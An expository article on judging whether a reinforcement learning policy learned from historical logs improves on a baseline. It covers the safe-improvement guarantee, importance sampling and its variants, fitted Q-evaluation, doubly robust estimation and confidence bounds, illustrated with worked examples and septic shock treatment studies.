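# Whether a reinforcement learning agent can be trusted to improve on a baseline when it is evaluated only on historical logs

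## The problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. The agent normally learns by trial and error. Hospitals and businesses can tolerate few mistakes, so researchers often give the agent a log of past decisions made by people or older software and have it look for a better way to decide. Someone must then use only records of current practice to judge whether the agent's method would improve on it.

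Treatment of septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, is a typical case. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, but whether and when to add a second drug, vasopressin, is an open question. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained an agent on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then applied its rule to the records of 10,217 patients elsewhere in the United States. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, whereas doctors had started it in 31%. That would be a large change in treatment, and the study's evidence for it comes entirely from patients whose doctors were not following the rule.

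Online shops face the same problem with lower stakes. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released about 26 million logged recommendations from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. Each row records which item the site displayed and whether the user clicked. Nobody knows what the same user would have done with a different item, and the items that the site's software favours fill most of the log. A shop has far more room than an intensive care unit to compare the old and new systems live, though Saito and colleagues point out that this takes time and money and may fail.

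### Policies, episodes and values

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. In the septic shock study, the state is a set of measurements for one hour (vital signs, laboratory values, organ support) and fixed facts such as age. The two actions are starting vasopressin and not starting it. The reward combines survival with changes in blood pressure, serum lactate, organ failure score and norepinephrine dose, using weights the researchers chose.

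An episode is one complete run of the task. In the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, it is a hospital stay, divided into one-hour steps and capped at 120 hours. The number of decisions in an episode is the horizon $H$. The return of an episode is its total reward, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The study uses a $\gamma$ of 0.99, so a reward that arrives 100 hours later counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value.

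Returns vary from episode to episode even under a fixed policy, because patients differ and luck intervenes. What matters for comparing policies is the average return that each would earn, its value:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the expectation runs over all the episodes that $\pi$ could produce.

The baseline policy $\pi_b$, which many papers call the behaviour policy or the logging policy, is the one now in use, and it produced the log $D$ of $n$ episodes. The new policy $\pi_e$, also called the evaluation or target policy, is the proposed replacement. Off-policy evaluation means estimating $J(\pi_e)$ from episodes that $\pi_b$ produced. In a shop the baseline is software, but in a hospital it is the combined habits of many doctors, and treating those habits as one policy with definite probabilities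 is an idealisation.

### A two-action example

A case small enough to work by hand will be useful for later calculations. There is one decision per episode, so $H = 1$, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The usual action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the alternative with probability 0.6. The baseline takes the alternative 10% of the time, while the new policy always takes it. The values are

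$$J(\pi_b) = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.51, \qquad J(\pi_e) = 0.60.$$

The new policy is therefore better by 0.09, but someone who has only the log doesn't know this. In 1,000 episodes, they see roughly 900 tries of the usual action, with about 450 successes, and roughly 100 tries of the alternative, with about 60. The new policy would never take the usual action, which makes up about nine tenths of the log.

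### The guarantee

Let $a$ now stand for a whole learning algorithm: something that takes in a log $D$ and puts out a policy $a(D)$. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the definition on which much of this field relies. The algorithm is safe if

$$\Pr\big(J(a(D)) \ge J(\pi_b)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

In words, the chance that the algorithm replaces the baseline with something worse is at most $\delta$. The user picks $\delta$, typically 0.05 or 0.01, according to how much harm a bad replacement would do. A smaller $\delta$ requires stronger evidence and therefore, usually, a longer log. The user can also change the threshold that the new policy must meet. *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course (Brunskill, 2019) replaces $J(\pi_b)$ with a chosen minimum value. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*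 (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) requires only $J(a(D)) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta$ for a stated margin $\zeta$, so when $\zeta$ is positive, a policy that meets the requirement may still be slightly worse than the baseline.

The probability is over the logs that could have been collected. The environment and the baseline are fixed, but running the same baseline in the same environment could have produced many different logs, and the learned policy depends on which one was produced.

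In the example, suppose instead that the alternative succeeds only 45% of the time. The baseline's value is then 0.495 and the new policy's is 0.45, so switching would be a mistake. A naive rule is to switch if the alternative succeeded in at least half of its logged tries. With 100 tries, the alternative has about an 18% chance of reaching 50 or more successes by luck. The rule would then switch by mistake, so it fails the definition at $\delta = 0.05$.

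The designer doesn't know the true success rates either, so the limit has to hold whatever they are. Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, makes this explicit for a team that has trained a new dialogue policy and holds only conversations produced by the deployed one. A sound rule deploys a policy that is no better with probability at most $\delta$, in every environment that the model allows. (Wang counts a tie as an error; the definition above lets it pass.)

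The 95% in a 95% confidence lower bound describes how often the method gives a correct bound across possible logs. Suppose a researcher computes from one log that 0.8 is such a bound on a new policy's value. It would be wrong to report that the value is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because once the log is fixed nothing random remains, and the value either reaches 0.8 or it doesn't. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) discusses this as one of two common misreadings.

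The other misreading, which matters more in practice, is that a new policy returned by a safe algorithm is an improvement with confidence $1 - \delta$. The definition limits how often the algorithm replaces a baseline with something worse, counted over all uses of the algorithm, including those that change nothing. If 1,000 teams each run a safe algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$ on their own problem, the definition permits about 50 of them to end up with a policy worse than their baseline. If only 60 teams get a new policy at all, 50 of those 60 policies could be worse and the algorithm would still be safe.

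This also means that safety in this sense is trivial to achieve. As Ozisik and Thomas note, an algorithm that ignores the log and always returns $\pi_b$ meets the definition for every $\delta$, but it is useless because it never improves on the baseline. It is much harder to keep the guarantee while often returning real improvements from logs of realistic size. A claim that a method is safe therefore means little unless we also know how often it returns a policy other than $\pi_b$.

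### The other meaning of "safe"

Outside this literature, "safe" usually has a meaning closer to its everyday one. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the term "heavily overloaded" and distinguishes keeping performance consistent from respecting safety constraints, such as limits on cost or harm. Work on constraints includes shielding, which blocks any action too likely to lead to an unsafe state.

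The guarantee above compares averages, so a treatment policy could pass while harming some patients badly, provided it helped others enough to make up for it. The guarantee is also relative to the baseline, so if current practice is dangerous, an equally dangerous policy passes. Galesloot and colleagues stress that safe policy improvement assumes an acceptable baseline and puts no limit on how dangerous the resulting policy is.

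The user can narrow the gap by choosing what to measure. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalise the definition to

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $g$ is any measure of undesirable behaviour that the user supplies. Setting $g(\pi) = J(\pi_b) - J(\pi)$ recovers the original definition. For a simulated diabetes patient they instead chose a $g$ that compares how much dangerously low blood sugar a new insulin policy causes with how much the initial policy causes. That is a statement about harm, and a useful one. It is still a statement about average harm relative to the baseline, which is weaker than a promise that blood sugar will stay out of the dangerous range.

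### Why careful baselines leave thin evidence

A responsible hospital or shop mostly does what it believes works, so its log contains plenty of evidence about the usual actions but very little about the unusual ones that a new policy would take instead. If the baseline in the two-action example took the alternative 1% of the time instead of 10%, a log of 1,000 episodes would contain about ten tries of it. If the baseline never took the alternative, the log would contain no tries of it, however many episodes were recorded.

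*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) notes that a baseline that chooses uniformly among actions would give the required variety, but that this can be ethically or financially prohibitive where some actions are undesirable. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the same conflict in commercial settings, where the policy that fills the log also serves customers, so the firm wants it to perform well while it collects data.

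A more random baseline does not always give better estimates, though. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that picks evenly among the ten best. They compared a uniform baseline, which chose evenly from the whole catalogue, with a focused one, which chose evenly among the ten items that looked best according to noisy estimates. A thousand observations from the focused baseline gave estimates of the new policy's performance as accurate as 100,000 from the uniform one, because nearly all the uniform baseline's observations were of items that the new policy would never show. Similarly, Thomas found that in a small grid-world task, logs from a nearly deterministic policy gave good estimates for another policy that favoured the same moves even more strongly, but poor ones for a policy that spread its choices more widely.

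How well logs can be used to evaluate a new policy depends on coverage, the overlap between what the baseline did and what the new policy would do. Logs from a cautious baseline can support small adjustments to current practice. They provide the weakest evidence about major departures from it, where the possible gain is often largest and a mistake would be worst.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees are mathematical results, and they hold only under conditions that the log by itself can rarely confirm. The main ones are these:

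- Coverage: the baseline gives some positive probability to every action that the new policy might take, so that $\pi_b(a \mid s) = 0$ implies $\pi_e(a \mid s) = 0$.
- Known action probabilities: the analyst knows how likely the baseline was to take each logged action, which ZOZOTOWN's software could supply and which doctors do not write down.
- No hidden causes: in the medical illustration of *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), the data contain all the information that clinicians used in choosing treatments.
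- Bounded returns: no episode can earn more or less than some fixed limits, which Ozisik and Thomas rescale to 0 and 1.
- An unchanging environment: the future resembles the period of the log, an assumption that fails, in the examples Thomas gives, when a robot wears out or bacteria become resistant to a drug.
- Sound records: the log describes what really happened, which is far from certain when, as Ozisik and Thomas point out, the data come from doctors' handwritten notes in a busy intensive care unit.
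- A reward that measures what matters: a policy can earn a higher return and still be worse for patients or customers if the reward leaves out something they care about.

Careful design can ensure some of these. A shop that randomises its own recommendations knows the action probabilities and knows that nothing outside the log influenced the choice. A hospital working from old records knows neither. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that factors missing from their data may have influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes, and they ran several checks for this.

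## Estimating a new policy's value from another policy's logs

An analyst can estimate $J(\pi_e)$ from the baseline's log in two basic ways. One is to reweight the logged returns so that episodes more likely under the new policy than under the baseline count for more. The other is to learn a model of how the environment responds to each action, then compute what the new policy would earn under that model. Reweighting gives the right answer on average, but the estimate from any single log can be far off. Estimates from a learned model vary less from log to log, though they may be consistently too high or too low. Most other methods combine the two.

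### Importance sampling

Reweighting goes by the name of importance sampling. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, Precup, Sutton and Singh first proposed it for this purpose in 2000. The derivation starts from the probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a particular episode $\tau$:

$$\Pr(\tau \mid \pi) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(R_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

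The policy supplies the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. Everything else belongs to the environment: where episodes start, what rewards follow, which state comes next. Dividing the episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the baseline cancels all the environment's factors, because they are the same in both. What remains is the importance weight:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_e)}{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

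This cancellation is why the method is usable at all. Nobody has to know how patients respond to vasopressin in order to compute the weight, only how likely each policy was to give it. The estimate is the average weighted return, where $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$:

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\, G_i.$$

Its average over all the logs that the baseline could have produced is correct, because the baseline's probabilities cancel too:

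$$\mathbb{E}[w\,G \mid \pi_b] = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_e)}{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_e)\,G(\tau) = J(\pi_e).$$

Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. The proof requires coverage, because an episode that the baseline can never produce drops out of the first sum. It also requires the true action probabilities.

In the two-action example, the weight is $1/0.1 = 10$ when the baseline took the alternative and $0/0.9 = 0$ when it took the usual action. So a log of 1,000 episodes contains about 100 informative ones. If 60 of those succeeded, the estimate is $60 \times 10 / 1{,}000 = 0.6$, which is right. A single episode contributes 10 with probability 0.06 and otherwise nothing, so its variance is

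$$10^2 \times 0.06 - 0.6^2 = 5.64,$$

and the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{5.64/1{,}000} \approx 0.075$. The new policy's true advantage over the baseline is 0.09, so the noise is nearly as large as the thing the analyst wants to detect. Had the new policy itself run for 1,000 episodes, the standard error would have been about 0.015.

Some of this noise is avoidable. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, derive the variance for the case where only a fraction $c$ of the log is informative:

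$$\frac{1}{n}\left[c\,v + \theta^2\left(\frac{1}{c} - 1\right)\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the true value and $v$ is the variance of the weighted returns among the informative episodes. Here $c = 0.1$, $\theta = 0.6$ and $v = 24$, so the 5.64 splits into 2.4 and 3.24. The 2.4 comes from luck in the outcomes. The 3.24 comes from luck in how often the baseline happened to try the alternative, which has nothing to do with how good the alternative is. Suppose it tried the alternative 110 times, with 66 successes. The observed success rate is exactly 0.6, yet importance sampling returns 0.66.

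### How the weights grow with the horizon

Now suppose each episode consists of $H$ such decisions, each followed by a reward of 1 or 0, so the new policy's value is $0.6H$. An episode matches the new policy only if the baseline took the alternative every time, which happens with probability $0.1^H$. A matching episode has weight $10^H$. A log of 1,000 episodes contains about ten matches at $H = 2$ and about one at $H = 3$.

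The log contains about one match on average, but the number varies a lot. With three decisions, there is a 37% chance of no match, which makes the estimate 0, and a 26% chance of two or more. Each match adds its full return to the estimate, so two typical matches give an estimate of 3.6 successes, more than the maximum of 3. The true value is 1.8, and the estimate's standard error is about 2.

The same pattern appears in the earlier grid-world task, where episodes last up to 100 steps and returns lie between 0 and 1. In 500,000 episodes from a policy that moved at random, about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, while one was 68. All the weighted returns together averaged 0.900, the new policy's true value to three decimals. Even though the estimator is unbiased, an analyst with only a handful of those episodes would probably have got an estimate far below 0.9, and very occasionally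 one far above it.

According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), if no action is more than $C$ times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline, the weight can reach $C^H$, and the likely error of the estimate scales with $\sqrt{C^H/n}$. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. It is harmless only when $C$ is very close to 1, meaning that the new policy barely differs from the baseline. In the septic shock study, where a stay could contain 120 hourly decisions, even a ratio of 1.1 at every hour would produce a weight of more than 90,000.

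A simple change reduces the damage. A reward at step $t$ cannot depend on actions taken after it, so there is no reason to multiply it by their ratios. Per-decision importance sampling, which some papers call step-wise, weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

$$\hat J_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, w_{t}^{(i)} R_t^{(i)}, \qquad w_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

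The estimate stays unbiased because the omitted ratios average to 1 in any state: $\sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s) = 1$. In the three-decision example, the estimate of the first reward now draws on about 100 episodes, the second on about ten and the third on about one, and the standard error falls from 2.0 to 0.87. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses this estimator because the whole-episode weights vary too much. The estimator has no advantage when the only reward comes at the end, as in many medical studies that score survival.

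### When nobody recorded the baseline's probabilities

A hospital's log doesn't record $\pi_b(a \mid s)$, so analysts estimate it, usually by training a model to predict what the doctors did. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) does this, then gives 5% weight to a uniform distribution over actions so that no estimated probability is zero.

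Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the baseline's action probabilities from the same log often gave a lower mean squared error than using the true probabilities. In the two-action example, if the baseline took the alternative 110 times in 1,000, its estimated probability is 0.11 and the weight is $1/0.11$. The 66 successes then give an estimate of exactly 0.6, because the weight corrects for chance variation in how often the baseline took the alternative.

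That result assumes the analyst can estimate the probabilities well. If the model of the doctors is poor, its errors multiply along with the weights. A model that puts each logged action's probability 10% too low makes the weight about eight times too large after 20 steps. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the resulting bias, and the bound grows exponentially with the horizon.

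### Weighted importance sampling

Another way to tame the weights is to divide by their sum instead of by the number of episodes:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w(\tau_i)\,G_i}{\sum_i w(\tau_i)}.$$

This is a weighted average of observed returns, so it cannot fall outside their range. In the one-decision example, it equals the alternative's observed success rate, and the standard error drops from 0.075 to about 0.049.

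The weighted estimate is biased, however. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, which estimates the *baseline's* value. As the log grows, the average estimate moves from $J(\pi_b)$ towards $J(\pi_e)$. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes this pattern for a related estimator. With little data, a weighted estimate therefore tends to make the new policy's value look close to the baseline's. If the log contains no match, both sums are zero and the estimate is undefined.

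The weights can also be normalised separately at each step. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) reports that this version is reputed to be the most practical of the family. The stability of normalised estimates can be misleading, though. In the three-decision example, when the log contains only one match, the whole-episode version gives a plausible estimate that is just the outcome of that one episode.

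### Learning how the environment responds

Direct methods don't use weights. The most straightforward one uses the logged transitions to fit a model of the environment, estimating how likely each next state is after each action and what reward to expect. It then simulates the new policy in this model and takes the average return as its estimate of the policy's value.

Fitted Q-evaluation skips the simulator and learns a value function, $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy afterwards. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it to check whether a policy learned from logs would respect limits such as keeping to a lane in a simulated car. Its inputs are the logged transitions $(s, a, R, s')$, the new policy, and a class of functions to fit, for example neural networks of a certain size. It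 needs no baseline probabilities. The procedure is:

1. Start with any guess $Q_0$, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each logged transition, compute a target: the observed reward plus the discounted value that the current guess gives to the new policy's choice in the next state, $y = R + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\,Q_{k-1}(s',a')$.
3. Fit a new function $Q_k$ that predicts $y$ from $(s,a)$ by least squares, and return to step 2.

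If $Q_0$ is zero, $Q_1$ estimates the immediate reward, $Q_2$ estimates the sum of two rewards, and so on. After the last round, the estimate of $J(\pi_e)$ is the average of $\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s_0)\,Q_K(s_0,a)$ over the starting states.

Fitted Q-evaluation can be much more precise than importance sampling. In the three-decision example, every decision happens in the same state, so the 1,000 episodes contain about 300 tries of the alternative, and fitted Q-evaluation pools them. After three rounds, its estimate is three times the observed success rate, with a standard error of about 0.085, compared with 0.87 for per-decision weighting. Jiang and Xie use a similar one-state task to make the same point. Importance sampling treats every sequence of actions as a separate case, whereas a value function combines data from the many sequences that pass through the same state.

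Pooling decisions that share a recorded state can mislead if the record omits something that affects the outcome. Suppose the alternative action works 60% of the time at the start or after the usual action, but always fails right after itself. A new policy that always takes the alternative would earn an average of 0.6 over three decisions, while the baseline would earn about 1.52. If the recorded state leaves out the previous action, pooling gives the alternative a success rate of 56%, because the baseline seldom took it twice in a row. The new policy's estimated value is therefore 1.68, which ranks it above the baseline even though it is less than half as good. A longer log would only make the analyst more confident in this mistake. Per-decision importance sampling would be far noisier, but its estimates would still average 0.6 because it weights sequences of actions and doesn't need the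 recorded state to be complete.

The choice of function class is another source of bias. The class must be able to represent both the true $Q$ and the new target that each round fits. This condition, called Bellman completeness, keeps the approximation error from multiplying from stage to stage, as *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) explains. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) relaxes the condition by reweighting the regression, although part of the error from an inadequate class remains in its bound.

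Jiang and Li's main objection to direct methods is that this bias generally can't be measured from the log. It is sometimes visible, though, as in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which studied sepsis treatment with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. After discounting, the doctors' actual results were worth about 30. The fitted model valued the learned policy at about 70, even though a policy under which every patient survived would have been worth only about 50.

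### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts from the learned value function and uses importance weights only to correct its mistakes. Let $\hat Q$ be the learned function, let $\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)$, and write $\rho_t$ for the one-step ratio $\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$. Jiang and Li work through each episode backwards from its end, with $D_H = 0$:

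$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(R_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The estimate is the average of $D_0$ over the log. Each step takes the model's prediction for the current state and adds the weighted difference between what followed and what the model predicted would follow. If $\hat Q$ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate $\hat Q$ is. Averaged over the baseline's choice of action, $\rho_t \hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $\hat V(s_t)$, so the two model terms cancel in expectation. Unbiasedness requires known action probabilities, coverage, and a $\hat Q$ fitted on different episodes from those it corrects. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li split the log into parts, correct each part with a function fitted on the others, and average the results.

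In the one-decision example, let $q$ be the model's guess at the alternative's success rate. The variance per episode is

$$2.4 + 9\,(0.6 - q)^2.$$

With a guess of 0, the variance is 5.64, the same as for ordinary importance sampling. A mediocre guess of 0.5 reduces it to 2.49, and a perfect one to 2.4. Only a guess above 1.2, which is impossible for a success rate, would do worse than no model. The remaining 2.4 comes from randomness in the outcomes, which no model of averages can remove. Jiang and Li prove that in longer tasks, too, a good $\hat Q$ removes the variance due to the baseline's random choice of actions, but not the variance due to random rewards and transitions.

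So the method doesn't remove the curse of horizon. With three decisions and a perfect $\hat Q$, the standard error is still 0.52, because the remaining differences between observed and predicted outcomes are multiplied by weights of up to 1,000.

The doubly robust estimator gets its name from the case where the analyst must estimate the action probabilities as well as the value function. The estimate then converges to the right value if either model is correctly specified. This is useful, but in a hospital both models are fitted to the same incomplete records and can easily both be wrong.

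Thomas and Brunskill combined the approach with normalised weights to get the weighted doubly robust estimator, which adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance. They then blended it with a purely model-based estimate in an estimator called MAGIC. MAGIC computes several estimates, each using importance weights up to a different step $j$ and the model afterwards, and averages them with weights chosen to minimise the estimated mean squared error. It measures each estimate's bias by how far the estimate lies outside a confidence interval around the fully weighted one. When data are scarce, that interval is so wide that almost any model's estimate falls inside it and appears unbiased, so MAGIC relies most on the model when the log provides the least data for checking it.

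Because each estimator has trade-offs, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* reports four estimates side by side: model simulation, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust. Disagreement among them is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all four use the same records and the paper's weighted doubly robust estimate also uses the fitted Q-function.

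### Weighting states instead of episodes

Marginalised importance sampling keeps the weights but applies them to situations. Instead of asking how much more likely the new policy was to produce the whole history up to step $t$, it asks how much more likely it was to be in state $s_t$ at that step, by any route:

$$\hat J_{\text{MIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\frac{d_t^{\pi_e}(s_t^{(i)})}{d_t^{\pi_b}(s_t^{(i)})}\,\rho_t^{(i)} R_t^{(i)}.$$

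Here $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ under policy $\pi$. The weights need not grow with the horizon because they contain no long product, but the analyst has to estimate the state ratios. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a method by Xie, Ma and Wang that computes them forwards from the first step, in a simulated programme of home visits to families. The simulation has only five possible states, so there are few ratios to estimate even at its longest horizon of 64 steps. When the state is a long list of vital signs, estimating the ratios is a separate learning problem that introduces its own bias. The method also relies on the recorded state as fully as fitted Q-evaluation does, so it would also give 1.68 in the example where the alternative never works twice running.

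The table compares standard errors in the repeated two-action example, where there really is only one state. Each figure is for 1,000 logged episodes.

| Method | $H=1$ (value 0.6) | $H=3$ (value 1.8) | $H=5$ (value 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.075 | 2.0 | 32 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.075 | 0.87 | 8.7 |
| Doubly robust, perfect $\hat Q$ | 0.049 | 0.52 | 5.2 |
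| Marginalised, exact state ratios | 0.075 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.049 | 0.085 | 0.11 |

Unlike the three methods above them, the bottom two depend for their accuracy on an assumption that happens to be true here.

### Effective sample size

Because a few large weights can dominate an estimate, the number of logged episodes is a poor guide to how much evidence there is. A better one is the effective sample size:

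$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ if all the weights are equal, and $k$ if $k$ episodes have the same nonzero weight and the rest have zero. In the one-decision example it is $(100 \times 10)^2/(100 \times 10^2) = 100$, and the standard error of the weighted estimate is roughly what 100 episodes from the new policy would give. With three decisions it is about 1.

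Real logs can come close to that. Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, with a decision every four hours. The policy chooses one treatment in each state, so a patient whose doctors ever departed from it gets a weight of zero. On average, only 25 patients had a non-zero weight. Gottesman and colleagues use this count as their effective sample size, and the formula above gives the same number or a smaller one. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched just 167 patients, because over a dozen decisions almost every patient's doctors depart from that treatment at least once.

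A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one doesn't show that the estimate is sound, because the formula uses only the weights of episodes in the log. Suppose a new policy takes each of two actions half the time, and the baseline takes the alternative once in 1,000 episodes on average. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no try of the alternative. If it contains none, every episode has the same weight, about 0.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum possible, although half of what the new policy does is missing from the log. The average weight reveals the problem in this case, because it is about 0.5 and should be close to 1 when coverage holds.

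The number also doesn't show which patients match. In the sepsis data, the 25 matching patients had stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients overall. Short stays match more often because they contain fewer decisions on which the new policy and the doctors could disagree. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise looking at the whole distribution of weights, although this can't detect a hidden cause or a wrong estimate of how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment.

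### Which way the errors run when actions are missing

If the baseline could never have produced some of the new policy's episodes, ordinary importance sampling leaves them out of the average while still dividing by $n$. In effect it gives them a return of zero. *RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives the exact error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_{\text{IS}}] - J(\pi_e) = -\sum_{\tau:\ \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b) = 0} \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_e)\,G(\tau).$$

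If no return is below zero, the right-hand side cannot be positive, so on average the estimator either undervalues the new policy or values it correctly. Negative returns can make it overvalue the policy. In the sepsis study, a death scores −100, so leaving out a fatal course of treatment raises the estimate. Rescaling all returns to lie between 0 and 1 prevents overvaluation on average.

Weighted importance sampling has no such protection, because it divides by the total weight of the logged episodes. This treats actions missing from the logs as if they earned the average return of the episodes that match the new policy. Suppose the one-decision example had a third action that the baseline never takes, and a new policy took the usual action half the time and this untried action the other half. Ordinary importance sampling would give 0.25 on average and the weighted version would give 0.50.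 If the untried action always fails, the true value is 0.25, and the weighted estimate is twice as high. If the untried action succeeds 60% of the time, the true value is 0.55, so the ordinary estimate is too low by 0.30 and the weighted one by 0.05.

Gottesman and colleagues got a dangerously misleading result when they applied a weighted per-decision estimator to a policy of never giving sepsis patients intravenous fluids or vasopressors. The policy scored higher than every other, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose care matched it were those whom doctors had left untreated, usually because they were less ill. In principle, large weights on the rare untreated patients who were severely ill would have corrected the estimate, but the log had too few of them.

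Fitted Q-evaluation and learned models also estimate values for actions missing from the logs, by extrapolating from other actions and states. They can overestimate or underestimate, depending on the function class, so their errors are harder to anticipate than those of weighted or ordinary importance sampling. Ordinary importance sampling tends to undervalue untried actions, which is an advantage when deciding whether a policy is safe. If returns are non-negative, a lower confidence bound on the estimator's mean is also a lower confidence bound on the new policy's true value, even where coverage fails.

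## Putting a confidence bound on the estimate

No estimate is enough by itself to establish an improvement, because it depends on which log the baseline produced. In the earlier case where the alternative succeeds only 45% of the time, the new policy is worth 0.45, but its importance sampling estimate from 1,000 episodes exceeds the baseline's 0.495 in roughly one log in four. An analyst who switched whenever the estimate beat the baseline would therefore switch to a worse policy five times as often as $\delta = 0.05$ permits.

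A lower confidence bound replaces the estimate with a more cautious number. It is a function $L$ of the log that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_e) \ge L(D)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The analyst switches to the new policy only if the lower bound $L(D)$ is at least the baseline's value $J(\pi_b)$. If the new policy is worse than the baseline, a switch requires the bound to exceed the new policy's true value, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Finding a valid bound is easy, since 0 works whenever returns are never negative, but it is hard to find one that subtracts as little as possible from the estimate.

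Most of the bounds below apply to the weighted returns $X_i = w(\tau_i)G_i$, which are independent draws with mean $J(\pi_e)$. Their average is $\bar X$, and the largest value they can take is $b$, which is 10 in the one-decision example.

To compare the bounds, suppose the analyst wants to certify at $\delta = 0.05$ that the original new policy, worth 0.60, beats the baseline, worth 0.51. Suppose also that the analyst knows the baseline's value exactly and that the estimate equals its mean. The log is then long enough once the bound subtracts no more than 0.09 from the estimate. Real estimates fall below their mean about half the time, so a log of the length given for each bound would certify the policy only about half the time.

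### Bounds that hold at every sample size

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound:

$$L = \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\ln 20 \approx 2.996$, the required number of episodes is

$$n = \frac{b^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2 \times 0.09^2} = \frac{100 \times 2.996}{0.0162} \approx 18{,}500.$$

If the new policy had produced the log, $b$ would be 1 and 185 episodes would be enough. Hoeffding's bound is loose here because it uses only the average and range of the data. It must hold even for the most spread-out distribution on $[0, 10]$, which has a variance of 25, whereas the actual variance is 5.64.

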